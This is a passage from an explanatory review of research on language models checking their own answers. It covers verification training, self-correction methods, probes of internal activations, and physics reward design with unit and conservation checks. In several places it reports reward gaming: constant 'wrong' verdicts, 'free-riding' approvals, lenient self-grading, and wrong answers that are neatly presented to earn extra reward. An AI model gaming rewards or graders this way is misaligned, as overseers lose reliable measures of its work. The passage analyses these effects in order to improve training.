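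To measure how much the checks helped, they also tried preventing them. Whenever a model began to recheck something, a program inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. This shortened the reasoning of three models by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. In a more selective version, the program looked up the 30 most similar past rechecks and inserted the sentence only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This shortened reasoning by 8% to 9% and changed average accuracy by less than a point in either direction. A minority of checks therefore seems to provide most of the benefit, and past checks give some indication of which ones they are.

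The models were not good at making that choice themselves. In both studies, they rechecked more on easier problems, where they were less likely to be wrong. An auditor would put more effort where the risk of error is higher.

Longer checking can even do harm. *More Yap Less Meaning* gave small models the correct answer and asked them to improve their reasoning.

 Even with that help, the 2026 study found that self-corrections beyond a certain length went with lower accuracy.

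### Where a model computes a sum and where it judges one

Researchers can also look inside a model to find how it checks answers. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced which parts of this stack compute a sum and which judge whether a written sum is right, using four small models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

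Each test problem requires adding two single-digit numbers. A correct solution might be that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples. The researchers put a wrong number in either the equation or the conclusion, and the model had to answer in one word whether the solution was valid.

You can find which parts of a model are responsible for its verdict by running it on a wrong solution and on the matching correct one, copying one component's activations from the first run into the second, and checking whether the verdict changes. There are too many components to test one at a time, so Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated all the effects from three passes through the model. They found that less than 0.1% of the connections between components were enough to reproduce the verdicts.

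A few attention heads, which are components that relate one position in the text to another, did much of the checking. These heads, in the lower and middle layers, responded strongly when the digits in the equation matched the digits in the conclusion. They compared the two written numbers without doing the addition. If a solution contains 5 + 8 = 16 and the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples, the numbers match, so the comparison misses the error. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right on about 60% of problems when the error was in one place, but only 12% when the same error was in both. The other models also did poorly on problems with the error in both places. Yet all four models always gave the right sum when they had to complete the equation.

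This seems to happen because the model largely makes its comparison before it finishes working out the sum. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the correct sum from the activations at each layer. It succeeded only in the upper layers, above the heads that compare the digits. When the researchers added activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B to those in layer 1, the model's accuracy on double errors rose by around 81 percentage points.

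This is good evidence that these models had the right sum and did not use it. However, the models are tiny by current standards, the sums all lie between 10 and 19, and the approximation may have missed some relevant components. The models also could not write out any reasoning before giving a verdict. A model that first writes "5 + 8 = 13" puts the result back into the text, where its lowest layers can read it. That could be one reason "Wait" and step-by-step checks help, although the experiment did not test this.

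### Reading correctness from the inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) also found unused information about facts. They asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions such as who someone married or which company made a product, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a probe on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. They compared the probe with the model's probability of producing each answer and its probability of calling that answer true when asked.

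The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably than either comparison method, by a relative margin of 40% on average. The margin ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among a model's answers gave 12% more correct answers than taking the model's single most likely reply.

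A misremembered population figure may therefore leave some trace that it is wrong, even if the model would confirm it when asked. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, so someone has to build and calibrate it from outside. It also covered only four kinds of fact, none of them a quantity.

Tsui calculated how the activations of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters differed, on average, when the same mistake appeared in the model's own reply and in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards those for the user's message made the models correct more of the mistakes presented as their own, while a random shift of the same size generally did little. Too large a shift could make the results worse. The word "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it appears to work through another mechanism.

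### An unused ability or a missing one?

A prompt or some training might bring out an ability that a model already has, but a model that lacks the relevant knowledge needs new information. For simple slips, the evidence suggests that models have the ability but don't use it. Small models approved 16 as the answer to 5 + 8 even though they had the correct answer, 13, available, and larger models corrected a mistake once it was presented as the user's rather than their own. Reasoning models now do much of this checking without being prompted, but they still don't use all of their ability. The Claude models in Yang and Wang's engineering tests rejected far more impossible problems when the prompt told them to check.

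The case is weaker for mistakes that a model has made itself and failed to catch. These matter most in a finished report, and they are hard for the model to see, because it has already fixed the easy ones. The probes suggest that models have some knowledge of these mistakes that they don't use. But in Tsui's test, which is the most direct, changing the label recovered at most about one in nine. A better prompt might recover more, but no prompt can supply a figure that the model never learned.

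## Training models to judge their own answers

Verification training rewards a model for how well it judges answers instead of for the answers themselves. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model only to solve maths problems and another only to judge its own answers, then compared the two.

### How verification training works

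Each round of training to judge has these steps:

1. The model attempts 128 maths problems eight times each, which gives 1,024 answers.
2. A program compares every answer with the key and labels it right or wrong.
3. The program throws out answers that are malformed, too long or have no single final result. It also drops any problem the model got wrong all eight times, because such problems are usually beyond the model and teach it little.
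4. From what remains, it picks 128 answers, half right and half wrong, spread over many different problems.
5. The model sees each problem with the chosen answer and judges it eight times.
6. Verdicts that match the label earn a reward.

The next round starts with the updated model and new problems. The model has to generate new answers each round because its mistakes change as it learns.

The balancing in step 4 is important because without it the model can learn to say "wrong" every time. Suppose a batch has ten answers, nine wrong and one right, and the model begins by guessing, so four of its eight verdicts on each answer are "right" and four are "wrong". The average reward is then 0.5 for every answer. Relative to that average, a "wrong" verdict on any of the nine wrong answers counts for +0.5 and a "right" verdict for −0.5. On the one right answer, the signs are reversed. All these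 verdicts update the same weights, so nine answers train the model to say "wrong" and only one trains it to say "right". Saying "wrong" every time would earn 90% of the possible reward, which is more than a model would earn by checking the answers and judging 80% of them correctly.

With five right answers and five wrong ones, the general pushes toward each verdict cancel out. A constant verdict scores 50% and the real checker still scores 80%, so the model can improve only by responding to something in the answer. The program has to rebalance every round because most answers are wrong early in training and most are right later.

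### What the training changed

Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model for 1,000 rounds each. The table shows how often each version correctly judged a set of maths solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

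The paper describes an asymmetry in which learning to solve problems does not make a model better at judging answers, but learning to judge answers makes it better at solving problems. The first half of this claim fits the two smaller models but hardly fits the largest, whose judging accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with training to solve and 5.0 with training to judge. None of the models tested had more than 7 billion parameters, so the asymmetry may be limited to small models.

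These scores also measure how well models check solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of those solutions were correct. If 60% were correct, a model that approved every solution would score 60%.

In another, more direct test of self-checks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered each problem many times, judged its own answers, and chose one by combining a majority vote with its verdicts. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, adding the verdicts slightly raised the accuracy of the copy trained to judge, from 55.2% to 56.4%. It lowered the accuracy of the copy trained to solve from 54.2% to 53.0%.

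The effect on solving is more surprising, since the copies trained to judge never earned a reward for a right answer. These are averages over six sets of maths problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Problems solved: trained to solve | Problems solved: trained to judge | Tokens per answer: trained to solve | Tokens per answer: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
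| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The largest model solved about as many problems while writing a quarter as much text. Chen and colleagues think the trained models recheck their work only when something looks wrong, and so skip the unproductive rechecks that make up much of a normal transcript. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems, then had models continue from there. The version trained to judge recovered clearly more often than the others.

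The comparison may make training to judge look better than it is, though, because the copies trained to solve were not very good. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.9% of MATH-500 after being trained to solve. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, measured 73.8% for the same model without any extra training, although with different settings. Chen and colleagues got their best results by alternating the two kinds of training, which raised average accuracy over training to solve alone by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points for the three model sizes.

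### SCoRe and the problem of models that stop correcting

Two years earlier, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had trained models to correct their answers without asking them for an explicit verdict. They called the method SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answers a problem, is told to fix any error there might be, and answers again. The table gives results on MATH-500 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the last two columns as shares of all problems.

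| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Imitation failed for two reasons. A model trained only on successful corrections never learned when to leave an answer alone, and one trained on a fixed set of old mistakes got better at fixing those but worse at fixing the new mistakes it made as it changed.

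Reinforcement learning solves the second problem because the model practises on its current mistakes. But rewarding only the final answer taught the model to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which earns the same reward as making a mistake and correcting it.

SCoRe prevents this in two stages. In the first, the model earns rewards for better second answers while a penalty keeps its first answers close to what they were before training. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second answer earns

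r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁),

where α is a positive number. With α = 2, for example, correcting a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, leaving a wrong one wrong earns 0, and spoiling a right one costs 2.

With SCoRe, the second attempt went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Almost all of this 15.6-point improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The share of problems where the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell by 14.4 points, while the share where it corrected a wrong answer rose by only 1.2. Results on programming were more encouraging, with accuracy rising from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

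### Solving and judging in the same run

Later methods train models to judge their answers as well as produce them. *PAG* (2025) has one model alternate between solving a problem and judging the result, and the model revises only if it judges the answer wrong. Liu and colleagues mixed the two tasks in every training step, so the model learned from both its latest solutions and its judgements of them.

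Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, had the model write its answer and its verdict in one go, which took 51% to 71% of the training time of Liu and colleagues' method. The reward depends on both:

| | Model calls its answer right | Model calls its answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 0.25 |

The rewards in this table determine how confident a model must be to approve its own answer. If the model assigns probability p to its answer being right, the expected reward is p for approving it and 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p) for rejecting it. Approval has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third. A model that maximised this reward would therefore approve an answer to which it assigned a 60% chance of being wrong. That may be fine for training a better solver, but an auditor would want a much stricter threshold.

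Early in training, Pan and colleagues' models called nearly all of their answers right. The reward for verdicts rose anyway, because the answers were improving and more of these approvals were therefore correct. The models started to earn more reward by spotting errors only when the answers began improving more slowly. Pan and colleagues call the first phase free-riding. Balancing the batch is meant to prevent the same problem.

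Both studies report large gains in judging. The 7-billion-parameter model judged its own answers correctly 46.6% of the time after training only to solve problems, 69.2% with Liu and colleagues' method and 73.7% with Pan and colleagues'. The share of problems it solved also rose slightly, from 41.7% to 42.9% and 44.1% respectively.

These judging scores need the same caution as the financial tests in which models flagged every case. A model that solves few problems can get a high judging score by rejecting every answer. After training only to solve, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 24.0% of problems and judged 26.8% of its answers correctly, about what it would get by approving nearly all. Liu and colleagues' method raised the judging score to 74.5%, but the model trained with it solved only 24.4% of problems, so calling every answer wrong would have scored about 75.6%.

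The comparison is more favourable for Pan and colleagues' largest model:

| Problem set | Answers right | Score for the better constant verdict | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 59.0% | 70.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 53.1% | 76.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 64.6% | 47.5% |

On three of the five sets, the model had clearly learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. On AIME, a hard math competition, it did no better than if it had called every answer wrong. On Minerva it did much worse than calling every answer wrong would have, and no better than before training. Minerva draws on university science courses and is the least purely mathematical of the five, so this result is a bad sign for checking quantities in other fields. Catch rates and false alarm rates would show more than a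 single accuracy figure, but neither team's main results include them.

Among 7-billion-parameter models trained only to solve problems, Liu and colleagues' model judged 46.6% of its own answers correctly, while Chen and colleagues' model judged 68.8% of another model's answers correctly. The studies used different starting models and problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the earlier evidence that models find others' mistakes more easily than their own. The asymmetry that nearly vanished in Chen and colleagues' largest model might have been much greater if that test had used the model's own answers.

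*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also complicates the claim. Across maths, coding, science and instruction following, models trained to solve problems also got better at judging final answers, but they sometimes got worse at judging individual steps.

### From a verdict to a diagnosis

Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't tell a model what to change. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) found in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only marginally when a model then revised its solution.

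One method uses the fact that a model can often find the flaw in a solution by comparing it with a correct one. During training, one copy of the model sees the reference solution and writes a critique of the attempted solution. A second copy, which sees only the attempt, learns to produce the same critique and is also rewarded for a correct verdict. After training, the second copy checks solutions without a reference.

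They tested this on maths problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once in 32 attempts but less than 20% of the time. After up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision, accuracy was 20.6% with an untrained checker and 27.4% with a trained one. On problems that the model had never solved, training the checker roughly doubled accuracy, to 5.5%.

Better verdicts were only part of the reason; better critiques also helped. In one test, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the checker's verdicts with correct ones from the answer key and varied only the critique. On the easier of the two sets, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with the trained checker's critiques than with the untrained checker's. If a payroll figure is wrong, for example, "you used monthly pay as annual pay" is a more useful critique than "this is probably wrong".

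### Teaching a model to question the question

The methods described so far assume that the problem has an answer. In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) trained a model, DeIllusionLLM, to decide whether a question makes sense before answering it.

One of their examples is a question about the F1 score of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into positive and negative. The F1 score combines precision (the share of cases the classifier calls positive that really are) and recall (the share of positive cases it finds). In the question, the data have equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and the classifier's stated accuracy is 95%, its precision 90% and its recall 85%. GPT-4 put the precision and recall into the formula, 2 × 0.90 × 0.85 / (0.90 + 0.85), and answered 0.874.

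The calculation is correct but the figures are impossible. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, a recall of 85% means the classifier misses 15 positives. Even if it gets every negative right, its accuracy can't exceed 92.5% (185/200). This is a simple bounds check, and GPT-4 did identify the inconsistency when asked whether the question had a problem.

Ahn and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 faulty science questions and tested models on 1,000 of them that two annotators had independently judged faulty. Qwen2.5-72B identified the fault in 95.0% of these questions when asked whether there was one, but in only 10.8% when just asked to answer. Because all the questions were faulty, the test did not measure how often the model would wrongly report a fault in a sound question.

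DeIllusionLLM is a version of Qwen2.5-72B trained on two of the original model's responses to each training question, an ordinary answer and a diagnosis of what might be wrong. A marker at the start of each response shows which kind it is. When DeIllusionLLM receives a question, it first produces one of the markers, and then either a diagnosis or an answer. Since a single marker could have little influence among hundreds of other tokens, the training gives it a separate weight.

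After training on its own diagnoses, the model objected to 67.8% of faulty questions without a hint, up from 10.8%. When it was trained on a GPT model's responses instead, it objected to only 42.7%. This difference suggests that the model already had much of the ability before training.

One weakness is that the training data pair every question with both a diagnosis and an answer, so they don't directly teach the model which questions deserve a diagnosis. Ahn and colleagues gave diagnoses a weight of 1 and answers a weight of 0.6. A model that fitted the markers perfectly would therefore choose diagnosis 62.5% of the time (1/1.6) for any of these questions, faulty or not.

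In practice the models chose somewhat better than that. The version that learned from GPT chose to diagnose 54% of faulty questions, 32% of ordinary cause-and-effect questions, and 20% of ordinary graduate-level science questions, though it usually still answered the ordinary ones. The version that learned from its own responses lost about a point of accuracy or less on each ordinary set, so it can't have refused many questions that it would otherwise have got right.

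DeIllusionLLM still missed some blatant errors. One question had a robot arm lifting gears that weigh −2 and −5 kilograms, and the model ignored the minus signs and answered. Another asked how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill over ten years. The model assumed that a pool holds 200,000 litres and answered about 0.9. Ahn and colleagues count this as a failure because the question gives no pool size, but someone making a rough estimate would also assume a size and state it. Training a model to reject every question with a missing quantity could make it worse at forming expectations.

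### Training without an answer key

All of these methods need an answer key during training, and most business figures don't have one. Using the model's own verdicts as the reward instead is risky. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, found that without a safeguard in training, a model that grades itself tends to become too lenient, so its rewards rise without a matching improvement in its answers.

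Another substitute is a majority vote, in which the model's most common answer is used as the answer key. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), this can work even when many of the votes are wrong, as long as the errors are specific to individual questions. The misleading training updates then point in different directions and largely cancel out. They should not cancel out if the model makes the same kind of error across many questions. Estimates of quantities therefore seem poorly suited to this method, since models consistently overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

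### Does the skill transfer to estimates and business figures?

Nobody seems to have trained a model to judge maths answers and then tested whether it became better at sanity-checking its own estimates, ratios or business figures. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside mathematics, and Pan and colleagues say much the same about theirs.

Some studies show that a method works in a second field after new training in that field. Wu and Raghunathan trained a checker for science questions in the same way as their maths checker. On questions that Qwen3-8B had never solved in its initial attempts, the model's accuracy was 2.1% with an untrained checker and 21.0% with the trained one. This shows that the training method transfers, but a company would still need a set of problems with known answers from its own field.

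Evidence on whether the skill itself transfers is thin and mixed. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the best judge of individual steps was a model trained on long tasks with tools, which is a hopeful sign. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026) reports less encouraging results for models that learn from a checker's verdicts on questions with images. On a maths set, this training raised accuracy on new questions from 65% to 73%. On a broader set of subjects, one pair of models improved by 3.8 points on the questions used in training but got 0.8 points worse on new ones, a decline that measuring only the training questions would have missed.

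*Do I Really Know?* (2026) reports that, for recalled facts, examples of self-checking from one family of models did not reliably teach another family when to withhold an answer. A possible explanation is that the examples reflect gaps in the first family's knowledge, which may differ from the second's.

*Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on questions whose answers can be checked with simple rules. This rewards the model for correct answers, as in ordinary maths training, but doesn't test whether it can judge its own answers.

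In *FormaFin*, the closest work on business ratios, Hall and Eiers (2026) trained small models to turn the conditions in loan agreements into formulas. For example, an agreement may require a company's debt to be no more than 3.0 times its annual earnings. A program tests the model's formula at ratios of 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06. The first two should pass and the third should fail, and the reward rises with the share of correct results. The training needs no answer key, because the limit is in the agreement.

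Hall and Eiers then used the formulas to check seven language models' answers about whether borrowers complied and how close they were to a breach. The formulas caught 95.6% to 99.7% of wrong answers, with a false alarm rate of 4.3% to 5.7%. These results are excellent, but they come from an outside check against an exact limit. If a borrower understated its debt by a factor of ten, the formula would correctly show the understated figure as compliant, because it includes no estimate of what the debt should be.

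The study also gives an example of two models making the same errors. The models, which were trained separately after a shared first stage, wrote equivalent formulas for 132 of 143 loan conditions, but 19 of those formulas differed from the reference reading, mostly by applying a limit too early.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, studied self-checks of financial answers without changing the models' weights. A general request to check and revise recovered 8.1% of the required facts that a draft had missed, but damaged 6.7% of those it had got right. At those rates, checking recovers more facts than it damages only if the draft is missing more than about 45% of them. They then trained a small statistical model on labelled drafts to predict which ones needed repair, and limited what the language model could change, which recovered 14.6% and damaged 2.1%. But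 they had to calibrate this method separately for every combination of model and dataset, so the result isn't evidence of transfer either.

Even if the skill did transfer, it would need adjusting, because half the answers in a balanced training batch are wrong, compared with perhaps one in twenty in a finished report. At the report's error rate, a model that correctly judged 70% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones would raise about eight false alarms for every error it caught.

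It would not be hard to test directly whether verification training in maths transfers to business figures. Researchers could have a model produce payroll ratios, market sizes and forecasts of past years' costs from company documents, and compare them with audited or published figures. Copies of the model with and without the training would then judge the same numbers. Researchers would need to report both catch rates and false alarm rates, and count errors from misreading a document separately.

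## Rewarding specific checks such as units and conservation laws

Verification training rewards a model for correctly judging whether an answer is right, and leaves it to work out how to judge. A trainer could instead reward the checks a physicist would make, such as whether the units match or energy is conserved. These checks seem to provide extra information with little extra work, since a program can test the units in a solution even when the final answer is wrong. Researchers tried several versions in 2026, and the results ranged from a large gain to an apparent loss.

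### The Physics-R1 experiment

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained the same model with two different rewards. The model was Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which has 8 billion parameters and accepts images as well as text. It practised on 2,268 physics problems and made 16 attempts at each one in a batch. One reward was 1 if the final answer matched the key (to within 1% for numbers) and 0 otherwise. The other added four terms:

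reward = answer + format + units + steps + conservation,

with any total above 1 cut to 1 and any total below −1 raised to −1.

| Term | Value | What the program tests |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 or 1 | The final answer matches the key. |
| Format | 0 or 0.10 | The final answer is in a marked box. |
| Units | 0 or 0.15 | The solution contains at least one unit, and the program recognises every unit it finds. |
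| Steps | 0 or 0.20 | The working contains at least one fraction that algebra software can read. |
| Conservation | 0 or −0.25 | The final answer is more than 5% away from what an energy or momentum balance implies. This applies only to problems that come with the balance. |

Most of these tests are weaker than their names suggest. A solution that adds 5 metres to 3 seconds passes the unit test, because metres and seconds are both recognised units. A readable fraction passes the step test even if it has nothing to do with the problem.

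The reward is also capped at 1. A right answer in a box already earns 1.10 before the cap, so good units and readable steps can only raise the reward for wrong answers.

The table compares the two versions after 60 training steps. The last four tests have open-ended answers, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded.

| Test | Before training | Answer-only reward | With the extra terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX (multiple choice) | 73.7% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
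| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The rewards made almost no difference on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended ones, the answer-only version led by 8.9, 6.4 and 4.9 percentage points on three tests and roughly tied on PhysUniBench.

### How the extra terms ranked wrong answers

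Yang's explanation relies on each attempt's reward counting only relative to the average for the same problem. (Here the software also divides the difference by the standard deviation.) Extra reward terms therefore matter only if they change how the attempts compare with one another.

Yang illustrates this with eight attempts at a mechanics problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. In the table, the push is this relative reward.

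| Attempt | Final answer | Working | Answer-only reward | Push | Reward with extra terms | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 19.6 | varies | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 5 | 42.0 | units and a fraction | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 6 | 19.8 | units only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| 7 | 42.0 | a fraction only | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| 8 | none | rambling | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

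(The last column follows from the rewards shown. Yang prints slightly different values.)

Training reinforces all four right answers equally under either reward, however good their working. The extra terms change only how the wrong answers rank. An answer of 19.8 is just over 1% too high, yet training discourages it twice as strongly as a neatly presented 42.0. Any sensible estimate of the force would reverse that order.

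In the training data, the extra reward terms changed the ranking in 14.3% of pairs of attempts at the same problem. Both attempts were wrong in 87% of those pairs. When every attempt at a problem is wrong, the answer-only reward provides no training signal, while the extra terms mostly train the model to present wrong answers better.

The mechanism is convincing, but the measured gap is less certain. Yang trained only one model with the extra terms. Three runs with the answer-only reward that differed only in random seed scored 32.2%, 43.1% and 43.4% on PhysReason, a wider spread than the 8.9-point gap. However, the two higher-scoring runs were further ahead of the model with the extra terms, so luck in the answer-only run doesn't explain the result.

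The choice of grader is a bigger problem. When a second model, Qwen3-32B, graded the same PhysReason answers, the version with the extra terms scored higher, 53.5% to 51.9%. It also scored higher on PhysUniBench, 56.1% to 52.5%. Yang suggests that the extra terms taught the model to write neat answers that are almost right, which a lenient grader accepts. That fits the explanation above, but it means the size of the loss depends on the grader. Yang also did not test the four terms separately, so the experiment can't show whether a better unit test would have helped.

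### Stricter tests of units

*Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) used a stricter test of units. A separate language model judged whether the stated unit was correct, whether the solution used the right physical principle, and whether its reasoning was valid. The reward gave the answer a weight of 0.50, principle and reasoning 0.15 each, units 0.10 and format 0.08. The paper compared this reward with a simpler one for format and a correct answer.

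The stricter test didn't help either. Gemma 4 E2B's average accuracy on three sets of physics questions rose from 6.6% before training to 20.0% with the detailed reward and 20.9% with the simple one. Molmo 2, with 7 billion parameters, fell from 8.2% to 5.8% with the detailed reward and rose to 10.7% with the simple one, though its results varied a lot between runs.

In the training logs, the unit score for Molmo 2's properly formatted attempts rose from 0.70 to 0.86 and the principle score from 0.80 to 0.90, while the correctness score stayed near 0.06. Right answers were so rare that a reward for correctness alone would have given attempts different scores in only 28% of groups. The full reward did so in 89%, so in many groups the model was learning only from the other reward terms.

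This was a problem because those terms did not reliably track correctness. Among attempts at the same problem, the correlation between a right unit and a right answer was only 0.24 for Molmo 2 and 0.35 for Gemma. Valid reasoning correlated much more strongly with a right answer, at 0.64 and 0.72, but the same judge scored both in a single reply, which probably inflates these figures. Including reasoning in the reward still did not produce more right answers than the simple reward.

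### Right units, wrong numbers

Vo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework*, measured how much a model's accuracy on units can differ from its accuracy on numbers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on logic and physics questions. The reward gave 50% of its weight to exact answers, 20% to partly right answers, 15% to units in physics or citing the right premises in logic, 10% to the number of reasoning steps (up to four), and 5% to format.

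After training, the model scored 89% for units on 274 physics questions it had not seen. It correctly answered 97 of the 195 questions with plain numeric answers, but only 3 of the 48 with answers in scientific notation. Those counts include corrections by a separate physics program. The unit check cannot catch a wrong exponent, because a force of 2 × 10⁵ newtons has the same unit as one of 2 × 10³ newtons.

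The reward did not improve the score for units, which was already 92% before this stage of training. The score for reasoning steps rose from 51% to 72% across all the questions, while overall accuracy slipped from 56.6% to 55.9%. Vo and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation as Yang. The model made three attempts at each question, and these often earned the same reward for the answer. The other reward terms then determined which attempt was reinforced, and an attempt could easily come out ahead by including more steps.

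### A unit check as a gate

A trainer can also make a check a condition for earning anything at all. Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolicLM*, did this for equation discovery, in which a model receives measurements of several quantities and has to find the formula that connects them. The reward was

R = R_parse × R_dim × (w₁ × similarity + w₂ × match + w₃ × fit).

R_parse is 1 if software can read the formula, and R_dim is 1 if its dimensions are consistent. Each is otherwise 0. The terms in brackets measure how closely the formula resembles the true one, whether it has exactly the same structure, and how well it fits the data.

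This is a proper dimensional check, in which a program works through the formula from the inside out. It rejects a sum of a length and a time, or the sine of a mass, and requires the final result to have the dimensions of the target quantity. A formula that passes earns a reward only if it also resembles the true formula or fits the data.

A gate that gave a reward of 1 for a right answer with units and 0 for everything else would have ranked the eight mechanics attempts differently. The neat 42.0 would no longer have any advantage over 19.8. Among the right answers, training would reinforce the two with units in their working and discourage the two without, as if they were wrong. A gate is therefore harder to exploit than a bonus, but its false alarms do more harm.

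The reinforcement learning stage raised SymbolicLM's accuracy from 43.75% to 46.48%. The percentages appear to be fractions of 256 equations, which would make the gain seven equations. Yao and colleagues did not train a version without the gate, so its contribution to this small gain is unknown. Removing the physical information from the earlier training data, including the dimensions of each quantity, lowered accuracy from 43.75% to 42.97%, or about two equations.

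### Tests that run the solution

The clearest success came from tests that are much harder to pass by accident. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from quietly changing a problem to suit their calculations. In one example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail and then down an arc into an electric field. The model wrongly gives the two ends of the rail different heights, and later calculates a negative value for the square of the ball's speed, an impossible result that fails a bounds check. It then removes the contradiction by changing the problem, setting the electric field to zero.

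Their method, RLAWM, has the model answer in two parts. It first describes the situation, including the objects, the conditions and the laws that apply, and then writes its solution as step-by-step pseudocode. The reward is

R = 0.4 × description + 0.4 × tests + 0.2 × answer.

The description score measures agreement with a reference description. For the tests, a small model translates the pseudocode into a working program, and a checker runs the program and calculates the share of tests it passes, out of about seven on average. Some tests check whether quantities in the solution obey a conservation law, and others check whether the steps are consistent with each other.

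A third kind of check changes an input and runs the solution again. For the ball, the checker increases the arc's radius by 10%. The final speed should grow with the square root of the radius, so the solution passes if the ratio of the new speed to the old one is within 1% of 1.049. Printing a recognised unit or a tidy fraction doesn't help a solution pass this test.

The table gives the average share of sub-questions answered correctly on held-out PhysReason problems, for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

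| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 28.6% | 30.0% |
| Answer only | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| Answer and description | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Answer and tests | 42.5% | 45.3% |
| All three | 44.8% | 47.9% |

These gains suggest that partial credit should not always be avoided. A wrong answer could earn up to 0.8 under RLAWM, compared with 0.45 in the Physics-R1 experiment. Much of the extra signal in RLAWM also came from wrong answers, 64% of which passed at least some tests. Partial credit probably worked better here because passing the tests requires some correct physics, so wrong answers with more of the physics right tend to score higher.

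Part of the gain could come from the solutions the models practised on before reinforcement learning. The RLAWM models practised on solutions rewritten in the two-part format, while the answer-only models practised on the originals. The rewritten solutions made no real difference when Yang and colleagues gave them to a model trained with another reward, which scored 32.9% with them and 33.2% without. They did not try this with the answer-only reward on PhysReason. In one comparison where neither model had any such practice, RLAWM scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME maths contest and the answer-only model scored 46.7%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

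The checker also made mistakes in both directions. It gave no credit to 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran successfully, and its estimated rate of false passes was 15.8%. One wrong solution to a problem about an electrical circuit passed every test. It correctly calculated the two frequencies that define the circuit's bandwidth but wrote the difference between them as R/(2L) instead of R/L. The tests covered the calculated quantities, not the written formula. A test of rough magnitude would not have caught a factor of two, and a constant factor doesn't change how the result responds to its inputs. The method keeps a reward for the answer because the tests can miss errors like this.

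### Passing a check and running one

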